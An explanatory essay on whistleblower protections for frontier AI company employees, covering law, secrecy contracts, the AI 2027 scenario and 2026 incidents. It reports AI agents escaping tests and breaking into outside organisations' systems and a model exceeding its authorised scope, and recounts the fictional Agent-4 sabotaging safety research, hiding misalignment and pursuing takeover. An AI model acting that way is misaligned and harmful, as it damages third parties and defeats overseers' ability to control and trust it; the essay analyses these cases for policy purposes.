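# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees as an early warning of dangerous AI

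## Whistleblowing, secrecy contracts and AI companies: the background

Whistleblower protections are rules that stop employers from punishing people who report danger or wrongdoing at work. Most developed in response to fraud, corruption and unsafe workplaces. Since 2024, researchers, lawyers and legislators have argued over how to extend them to the staff of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

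These employees are singled out because they know things almost nobody else does. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies have a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but only weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

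To some extent this is true of any workplace. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned with human rights and the rule of law, notes that people inside an organisation are often the first to notice a danger and often fear they have the most to lose by speaking up. AI adds a complication because ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal activity, and the letter's signatories pointed out that many of the risks that worried them are not yet regulated. An engineer could watch a company do something reckless without seeing it break any law, and so have no illegal activity to report.

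### What counts as whistleblowing

Whistleblowing has no single agreed definition. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes an influential one from 1985 by Near and Miceli, two scholars of organisations, in which current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)7* (2014) defines a whistleblower more broadly, as anyone who reports or discloses information about a threat or harm to the public interest in the context of their work, in a private company or a public body.

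The difference matters for AI because a model may threaten the public interest before anyone has done anything illegitimate. Testing might show, for example, that a model is far better at breaking into computers than anyone intended. The Council's wording covers a person who reports this, but Near and Miceli's may not, because it requires a practice for which someone can blame the employer.

A hypothetical case shows how whistleblowing differs from leaking, resigning in protest and internal disagreement. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model gives usable help with making a dangerous pathogen, and the managers decide to release the model anyway and keep the result quiet. A tester who takes the result to the state attorney general is blowing the whistle. A colleague who sends a journalist the model's name and launch date is leaking, which means passing confidential information to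 outsiders without permission, whatever the motive and whether or not the public has a stake in it. If the head of testing quits and writes online that she no longer trusts the company's judgement, but doesn't mention the pathogen, she is resigning in protest, and her readers learn that something is wrong but not what. A researcher who argues in the launch meeting for a month's delay, loses the argument and goes back to work has taken part in internal disagreement, which is normal in a healthy company.

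These categories overlap. If the tester sends the pathogen result to the journalist, she is leaking and, on either definition above, probably also whistleblowing. Her employer will call it a leak, while she will call it whistleblowing. The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that anyone who reports a risk should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but people can disagree in good faith about what was necessary.

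A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell legitimate disclosure from a breach of confidentiality. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that three of its safety researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that their dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. One of them, Tomek Korbak, replied that OpenAI had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. If so, he was doing ordinary work rather than whistleblowing. By 9 October, OpenAI had not published enough detail for outsiders to settle the dispute.

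### Three places to take a warning

A worker can take a warning to the employer, to a public authority or to the public. The Council of Europe's recommendation uses "report" for the first two and "disclosure" for the third. Lawyers elsewhere call all three disclosures, so a memo to one's own manager can count as one.

The term "protected disclosure" comes from that looser usage. It means a report that the law shields from punishment because it meets every condition on who makes it, what it concerns and who receives it. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law site OnLabor. An outside auditor who found the same danger as a covered employee and told the same official would not be protected. A covered employee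 who took the same facts to a newspaper might not be protected either, since the law lists particular recipients, including certain federal officials, the state attorney general and certain coworkers.

Reporting a concern to the employer keeps secrets inside the company, which can act fastest and can check whether the concern is well founded. But it works poorly if the managers are the ones ignoring the danger. It can also leave employees with less legal protection. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the US Supreme Court held that employees who report securities violations only inside their company do not qualify for the anti-retaliation protection of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. European countries, by contrast, have tended to encourage people to try the employer first.

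A public authority can demand documents and impose penalties, and its officials are usually bound by secrecy themselves. But reporting to an authority works only if its remit covers the danger. A food inspector knows what to do with a report of contaminated meat, but it is less clear which official should receive a report that a model behaves differently when it appears to detect a test, or what that official could do next.

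Legislatures usually give less protection to workers who go to the public than to those who report to officials, partly because publication is irreversible. If a worker has misread the evidence, a regulator can close the file, but a newspaper story stays available to everyone, including competitors. Gantt writes that legislators must balance protecting employees who disclose something meaningful against protecting companies' legitimate interest in trade secrets. A confidential report to an official does much less harm to that interest than publication does. In the case of AI, a detailed public account of how a model helps with a weapon, or of how to get round its safeguards, could also be dangerous in itself.

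I think the case on the other side is also strong, at least where neither the employer nor the authorities are doing their job.

The letter's signatories argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. They accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if there is one, but said people should stay free to go public if there isn't.

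### Contracts, shares and retaliation

Two kinds of contract can keep an employee quiet. The first, a confidentiality agreement, forbids revealing a company's non-public information. Nearly every technology company uses these agreements, for decent reasons, since a rival who obtained a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work) would have the product without paying for the research. But an agreement that covers everything an employee learns at work also covers failed safety tests. The letter's signatories complained that such agreements blocked them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

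A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising a company, even with information that is already public. Suppose a newspaper has reported that half of a company's safety team has left. A former employee who repeats this and calls it a disgrace reveals no secret, so a confidentiality agreement would not stop her, but a non-disparagement agreement could. It covers opinions as well as facts, and it lasts for life if it has no end date.

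Such promises have force because of what an employee stands to lose. Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value that employees earn in instalments over some years. Vested equity is the part already earned, so people reasonably think of it as theirs, like last month's salary. For early employees, it can be worth more than all the salary they have received. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company initially made his vested equity conditional on a non-disparagement agreement. Gantt puts its value at about $1.7 million.

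Retaliation is any penalty an employer imposes because someone made a report. The usual forms are demotion, suspension, reduced pay and dismissal, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Threatening someone's vested equity is also retaliation and, unlike those penalties, it works on people who have already left.

Retaliation is hard to prove because employers dismiss people for many reasons, and a company that wants to be rid of a critic can generally find another one. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which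 she denies. Sayidali and her co-authors advocate for whistleblower legislation, and their account doesn't establish which side is right. They argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that colleagues who still work at the company draw their own conclusions.

In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg argue that few workers can afford to risk their livelihoods, even for the public good. They conclude that a law against retaliation must also give workers who suffer it a way to recover what they lost.

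### Short timelines and internal deployment

People with short timelines believe AI will probably be able to do most human intellectual work, or AI research itself, within a few years. If they are right, a warning system that takes a decade to build will not be much use.

One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR was reporting at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. These are mostly software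 tasks with clear success criteria, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for two days.

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model for its own work, before or without releasing it to the public. The model might write the company's code or run experiments to help develop its successor. Outside researchers and customers have no access to such a model, so only the company's staff, and any outsiders it chooses to let in, can test it or report problems with it.

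An unreleased model can still affect people outside the company. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model set up to carry out long tasks by itself) escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype. This was testing rather than internal deployment, but in this case too the public could not have known about the prototype beforehand.

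### Chronology, May 2024 to December 2026

- May 2024: Press coverage exposes OpenAI's practice of tying departing employees' vested equity to non-disparagement agreements. The company backs down.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees publish *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- 15 May 2025: Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduces the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. A House version by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, goes to committee the same month.
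- September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signs the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which takes effect at the start of 2026.
- June 2026: Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, propose nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, release a draft federal AI framework that also includes whistleblower protections, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports.
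- July 2026: Hugging Face discloses the break-in on 16 July, before it knows who was responsible. OpenAI accepts responsibility on 21 July.
- October 2026: OpenAI confirms that it has dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute its reasons.
- December 2026: The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still pending, after Grassley's attempt in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. The House version had not had a markup, the committee session that amends a bill, by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

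## Why forecasters of early AGI look to employees for warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In an April 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he writes that there is a "good chance" someone will train artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the decade. He uses the term to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every kind of cognitive work. He expects its developers to hide it for some months, with only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff knowing what it can do.

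Forecasters of early AGI expect AI companies to soon automate much of their own research. They also expect the companies to use their best systems for that work before selling them, and to keep quiet about it for competitive and security reasons. On this view, regulators and the public will find out late, and the companies' staff will see the evidence of danger first.

Employees could be the first to see a danger even if AGI were fifty years away. Their warnings matter more if AGI is close, because governments would have little time to hire inspectors or pass laws that let them inspect AI companies themselves.

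Kokotajlo and several colleagues also turned the argument into a story, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month as it automates its research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story was a forecast in the sense that each step was "our best guess" of what would most likely come next. The whistleblowing happens after 2026, and he and his colleagues warn that their guesses about that period are much less grounded.

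### How soon AI research might be automated

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has an AI by March 2027 that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. By September it has one better than any human at AI research. AI 2027 describes this pace as roughly a median guess, but treats progress up to five times slower or faster as plausible.

AI 2027 relies on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. By the figures it used, that horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. According to the forecast, if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability.

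In July 2025 the authors moved their median forecast a year and a half later, but they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

OpenAI has similar ambitions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as aiming for an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

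The best objection is that finishing well-defined tasks is different from knowing which experiments are worth running. AI 2027 partly accepts this. In its scenario, OpenBrain's AIs master coding well before they acquire good research judgement, because feedback on judgement comes slowly and there is little data to learn from. If that gap took ten years to close instead of a few months, employees would still know more than outsiders, but a slow investigation of their reports would do less harm.

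### Whether companies will keep their best systems in-house

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI companies will keep advanced systems for their own use instead of selling access. The report comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and its argument is mainly economic. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. If a company could use AI to turn hundreds of researchers into the equivalent of tens of millions, the money from selling access to its models might look trivial. Selling access would also put the system in the hands of competitors.

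The evidence for this is thin, as Stix and her colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. Kokotajlo guesses the usual gap between a new capability and its announcement is three to nine months. But a company can spend six months testing a product and preparing to sell it, so a delay of this length doesn't show that anyone meant to keep the model for internal use.

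Competition may also push companies to release quickly. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals release their own models in July 2027, and OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of the system it has been using since March. The AI Futures Project later published a variant of the scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two competitors trail OpenBrain by only a month, because that looked closer to the real race at the start of 2026. A company with a one-month lead would have much to lose by holding back a product for nine months.

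This objection seems right about products, but it weakens the argument less than it first appears to. In the scenario, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public but keeps the more capable Agent-3 internal. A delay also matters more when research is moving faster. In June 2027, OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress at ten times the normal pace, so a three-month delay would hide about two and a half years of progress at the normal pace.

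The version that staff use may also be more dangerous than the one sold to the public. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. An internal system may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Someone who tested only the public version would miss these risks.

### Why a company might keep quiet

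Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to fear a public backlash and to worry that rivals will race harder if they learn how far ahead the project is. They may also fear that the government will slow or stop the project. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off its funding.

He also predicts that the leaders will tell the White House, even if their motives are bad. If they didn't tell the President, a whistleblower might alarm him into closing the project. If they had already briefed him and asked for his help against Chinese spies, his first reaction would be to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

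On the other hand, AI companies want to impress investors and recruit researchers, and their chief executives talk constantly about how close they are to AGI. Such statements make up much of the evidence Stix and her colleagues give that advanced AI is near. It's hard to believe that a company like this would say nothing for a year about the most impressive thing it had ever built. But it could easily boast about what a system can do while withholding a worrying safety test result, and a whistleblower would then have to supply that result.

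Kokotajlo acknowledges that secrecy might fail for technical reasons. For example, if training AGI required a system to learn from millions of customers, the company could hardly conceal it. But he thinks concealment will probably be feasible, though he would be glad to be wrong.

### What outsiders could learn without an insider

When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals. A regulator with the power to demand documents may still not know there is anything to ask for.

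Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights on request, but officials would first need to know which developer to ask. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could breach the act by running a highly capable internal system for years, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it.

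This is a strong claim about a single bill. Under California's 2025 law, by contrast, large developers must send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, so officials there don't depend wholly on insiders. Kwon and Casper object that these officials don't receive the underlying test data and have no independent way to check the summaries.

Definitions can also keep officials uninformed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the British government's AI Security Institute before deployment. The agreement counts only external release as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about the systems OpenBrain uses only internally.

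Outsiders sometimes find out about a danger first, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI accepted responsibility. But they can find out this way only after the danger has reached someone.

### Whether employees would recognise the danger

Employees who are close to the evidence can still misread it. They often join a company because they share its outlook, and those who own stock in it have a financial reason to keep that outlook. In *AI 2027*, most of the people who know about Agent-3 wrongly believe that it has absorbed the principles OpenBrain tried to teach it. When the White House later considers replacing the chief executive, intense protests from employees persuade it not to.

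One worried engineer with good evidence is enough to start an investigation, even if most colleagues disagree. The problem comes later, when officials who lack the expertise to judge the matter hear those colleagues say that everything is fine.

Stix and colleagues note that even people with access to an internal system might not know all of its capabilities, including the dangerous ones, or how the company plans to use it. Kwon and Casper add that a whistleblower has to recognise a problem, understand why it matters to a regulator and accept the risk to their career even where the law protects them. They consider whistleblower protections valuable but limited, because regulators who hear only about problems don't learn what normal operation looks like.

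Outside evaluators might see as much as employees do if they had enough access. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives them only the public version, Agent-3-mini, a week before release. One evaluator still finds that, after some extra training on public data, the model can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. Stix and colleagues want qualified experts to test systems for deceptive behaviour before internal use begins, with enough time and with access to the model's written reasoning. An evaluator with that access could know more about a model than most of the company's staff, and would have less reason to hope that it was safe.

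This is probably the best alternative to relying on employees, but it has some of the same weaknesses. Stix and colleagues would have the experts sign confidentiality agreements too, and a company that invites evaluators in can generally stop inviting them. Evaluators also learn from conversations with staff, and if Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI is right, an employee can be fired even for talking to an invited evaluator.

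### The leaked memo in AI 2027

The whistleblowing episode begins in September 2027, when OpenBrain is using Agent-3 to test its successor, Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when it has no reason to. Each finding could be harmless on its own, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend.

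The safety researchers circulate a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until they understand what is happening. Leadership is interested but reluctant, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

In October somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns of Agent-4 under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House, already nervous, sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The worried researchers can now make their case to people outside OpenBrain.

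*AI 2027* has two endings, which split at the committee's decision. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem, and Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves its own goals. The scenario describes December 2027, two months after the leak, as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of staying in control. In the "slowdown" ending, according to the AI Futures Project's later summary, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

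The same leak comes before both disaster and rescue. It gets the researchers a hearing, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. But the authors made up both the leak and the vote, so the episode is evidence only of what some well-informed people find plausible. The authors also say they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending.

### Main source or backstop

In the scenario, a whistleblower is the public's only source of information about Agent-4. The same forecasters give employees a smaller role in their policy recommendations, perhaps because a plan that depends on somebody leaking a memo is unreliable.

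In October 2024 Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, proposed four measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed a few weeks earlier, but agreed that the public knew too little. Their four measures were:

- Companies would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, without saying how they had achieved it. A federal institute could publish the news without naming the company.
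- They would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
- They would publish their safety cases, the arguments for why their models won't cause a catastrophe, with sensitive parts removed. No regulator would have to approve them.
- The law would protect employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested starting from the protections in the final version of SB 1047.

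Ball and Kokotajlo called these protections "essential to hold AI companies accountable to the law and to their own commitments". The protections make employees a check on the other three measures. For example, a company might leave a failed test out of its published safety case, and probably only an employee would notice.

Kokotajlo's essay relies on employees even less. He wants companies to publish how their best internal systems perform and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to them. He also wants companies to encourage staff to post their opinions of the safety case online, including critical ones, without asking for approval. This goes further than the first of the four demands in the "Right to Warn" letter, which asks companies not to ban such criticism. But he mainly hopes that having thousands of people examine the systems would make the world depend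 much less on a few brave insiders.

Stix and colleagues are the clearest in treating whistleblowing as a backstop. They recommend testing before internal use, limits on who may use a system, an oversight board and regular reports to government. They add whistleblower channels and incident monitoring to deal with threats that "might still go undetected".

The AI Futures Project has since moved further towards openness. Its newer scenario, *AI 2040*, favours an agreement between the United States and China under which the public could see nearly all AI research as it happened, while model weights stayed locked in data centres. Whistleblowers would then have much less to reveal. Nothing like this exists yet, so for now the public has to rely on whistleblowers as a backstop more than any of these forecasters would like.

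### How the number of informed people changes the odds

Only people who know enough about a danger can warn others of it. Suppose, for illustration, that each informed employee has a 1% chance of speaking up, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* of them stay silent is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each informed person independently has a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 87% with 200 people and about 10% with 10. Kokotajlo expects only "a few dozen people" to be responsible for working out whether the latest systems are trustworthy. If that means 36 people, the chance is about 30%. Ten people would each need an 18% chance of speaking out to match the 200.

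Restricting knowledge inside a company therefore makes a warning less likely even if employees remain as willing to speak up. They would probably become less willing too, because a company can investigate ten suspects for a leak much more easily than two hundred. Restrictions can also split the evidence between teams. Neither of the odd results about Agent-4 meant much alone, so if one team had known only about the noise and another only about the probes, there might have been no memo to leak.

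Automation shrinks the group further. Kokotajlo observes that an AGI project would need fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that only other AI systems will use some internal systems, so there might be no employee following the work closely enough to notice a problem.

The assumption of independence is the least realistic part of the calculation. Colleagues have the same managers and lawyers, and they all hear when somebody loses a job. Suppose the mood at the company is equally likely to be frightened or relaxed, and each person has a 0.1% chance of speaking if it is frightened and a 1.9% chance if it is relaxed. The average is still 1%, but the chance of hearing from at least one of the 200 drops from 87% to about 58%. If all 200 would make the same decision, the chance drops to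 1%.

Influence between colleagues can also help. The thirteen people behind the 2024 letter spoke together, which presumably made it easier for each of them.

It also matters which people know. Suppose 190 of the 200 would never speak and the other ten each have a 20% chance of doing so. The average is again 1%, and the chance of a warning is about 89%. If the company removes those ten, it loses 5% of the informed group and the chance falls to zero. OpenBrain tries something like this in May 2027, when a defence contract requires its staff to have security clearances. It sidelines or dismisses some AI safety sympathisers for fear that they might blow the whistle. The memo still leaks five months later, so AI 2027 evidently doesn't assume that such a purge would be complete.

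### Protecting secrets from spies without silencing staff

Some people who expect AGI soon conclude nearly the opposite, that AI companies should lock down their secrets before foreign spies take them. Kokotajlo himself supplies some of the evidence in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, where he says security experts at major AI companies told him that "we're probably penetrated by the CCP already" (the Chinese Communist Party). The companies weren't trying very hard to stop it, because measures that might work would slow them down against competitors. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic's chief executive was predicting AGI by 2026, but the company had no plan for reaching the security AGI would require by then.

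*AI 2027* contains a good argument for the lockdown. In February 2027, Chinese agents use an employee's legitimate access to steal the weights of Agent-2 in under two hours. Eight months later, the main reason OpenBrain's leaders give for not pausing Agent-4 is that China is close behind. With better security, they might have had a long enough lead to listen to their own safety team.

Stix and colleagues recommend many of the measures a lockdown would involve. They want companies to grant internal access on a need-to-know basis and to require clearances for some staff. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, they want security strong enough to keep determined attackers from a company's weights and research secrets. By the arithmetic above, each of these steps also makes a warning less likely.

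Kokotajlo replies that secrecy tends to keep information from the wrong people. The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He used to oppose openness because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn what is happening whether or not Americans do. This argument is more convincing about a system's existence than about its weights, since a spy who knows that Agent-4 exists still can't run it. Kokotajlo accepts the distinction and wants the weights kept away from terrorists.

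Protected reports to government partly reconcile the two positions. An employee can tell a cleared official that a model failed a safety test without handing over its weights or explaining how the company trained it, and a foreign spy learns nothing from the report unless the official's office leaks it. A company could then have strict security without being able to hide bad news. Stix and colleagues similarly combine restricted access inside the company with regular disclosure to selected agencies.

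This arrangement fails if the government is a partner in the project, because the people at the White House who receive an employee's report may have already decided that the project must go ahead. Kokotajlo thinks that the White House could suppress or discredit a whistleblower, and that probably no other part of the government could stop the project without the President's approval. He may be underrating Congress and the courts, but in *AI 2027* Congress does nothing until it reads about Agent-4 in the newspaper.

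This suggests that employees need to be able to warn someone who is cleared to hear secrets but has no stake in the project, such as a congressional committee or an independent inspector. Otherwise, the people who most want to keep a model out of Chinese hands may have nowhere to take a warning except a newspaper.

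## How internal AI incidents became public in 2026

The leaked memo in *AI 2027* is fictional, but 2026 produced real cases to compare it with. AI agents got into other organisations' systems several times during tests and internal research, and the public usually heard about it months later. Companies revealed most of the main cases, and no named employee revealed any. The companies mostly started looking for such incidents only after one victim had noticed a break-in and announced it.

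This is evidence against employees being the main source of warning, but it is inconclusive because a newspaper revealed two of the cases and its sources could have been employees.

### The main cases

| What happened, and when | When it became public | Lag | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: a Claude model got into outside systems during a test | 9 September | 7–8 months | Anthropic |
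| From April: Claude models got into three organisations' systems during tests | 30 July | 3–4 months | Anthropic |
| May: Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test | 18 September | 3½–4½ months | *Wall Street Journal*, then Google |
| 19 June: an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 24 September | 97 days | Australia's prime minister |
| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | 5 days (10 days) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
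| Undated: agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online during a British government test | By 5 August | Unknown | UK AI Security Institute |
| Undated: a Meta model had a similar accident during a test | By 18 September | Unknown | Meta |
| Undated: OpenAI paused a model built for long tasks | Week of 21 July, when OpenAI posted about such models | Unknown | OpenAI |
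| Undated: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | 28 September | Unknown | *Wall Street Journal* |

Each lag runs from the first known act against an outside system to the first public report, and is given as a range where the company disclosed only a month. The lag can be much longer if counted from an earlier event. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first unauthorised message between the company's agents to 12 May. Counted from then, OpenAI's lag is 70 days instead of ten.

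Even so, the Hugging Face case became public unusually fast. Every other case with a known date took at least three months. The typical delay may be somewhat shorter. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the cybersecurity company Manifold Security found a median delay of 70 days across 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version.

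The table leaves out many smaller disclosures. In September, OpenAI announced six more incidents and plans for a disclosure framework (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). In October, it announced another four, including two that it rated "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

### Who revealed them, and what employees did

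Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected an intruder on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the break-in, but the company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later. Its staff connected the alert to the break-in on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and disclosed it publicly the next day. Employees at both companies investigated as part of their jobs and with their employers' approval.

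Hugging Face was not a typical victim, because it used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had noticed nothing, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, began investigating only after OpenAI emailed it. A warning system that relied on victims would therefore have missed most of these cases.

Anthropic's disclosure followed directly from OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that staff began reviewing old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the following day, they had identified all three incidents from evidence that had been in the company's files since April.

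The same announcement seems to have prompted most of the later disclosures. Irregular, the security firm that had run the tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta, told all the affected companies about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI found the Medicare case in August during a wider review, which it had started partly because of the Hugging Face incident. These disclosures are therefore not independent evidence that companies generally disclose their own incidents. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in, OpenAI's alert on 19 July might have led to the same disclosures.

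Companies can also misjudge the incidents they report. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and further experiments pointed to recklessness and biased reasoning about whether the targets were real. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but for six weeks outsiders had only the milder account. OpenAI was slower to explain itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president was dodging journalists' questions two days after the company's announcement. The full technical report came out on 26 August.

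The government announced the Medicare breach after learning of it from OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had a written record of the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Government staff then worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters two weeks after the email, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The employees who wrote to Services Australia were giving official notice for their company, so they did not take the risks a whistleblower takes.

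The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the only outside evaluator in the table that made a case public. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) covered its findings on 5 August, the same day as a further disclosure from OpenAI. The institute ran the test itself, so it didn't need an insider at either company. Irregular, another outside evaluator, told its customers and left the public announcement to them.

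Google told the federal authorities and the three companies that Gemini had breached, but chose not to tell the public. It said it had no need to because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google confirmed the incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. By then, people at Google, Irregular, the three companies and at least one government agency knew. Any of them, not only Google employees, could have told the newspaper.

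An employee is a more likely source for the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed the *Journal*'s story that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. The results came from internal tests and there was no victim to complain, so someone at OpenAI, or someone they had told, presumably passed the news on. But companies also brief reporters deliberately, and a company might welcome a story about it putting safety before a launch.

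One employee, Jacob Coxon, warned the public during these months. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, the day before the company disclosed the January incident, but Anthropic had already found that incident in August. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes his warning as being about the industry's conduct in general.

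### How much sooner an employee could have spoken

An employee can warn only about something that somebody has noticed, so splitting each lag at the point when staff found out gives a better idea of how much a whistleblower could have helped.

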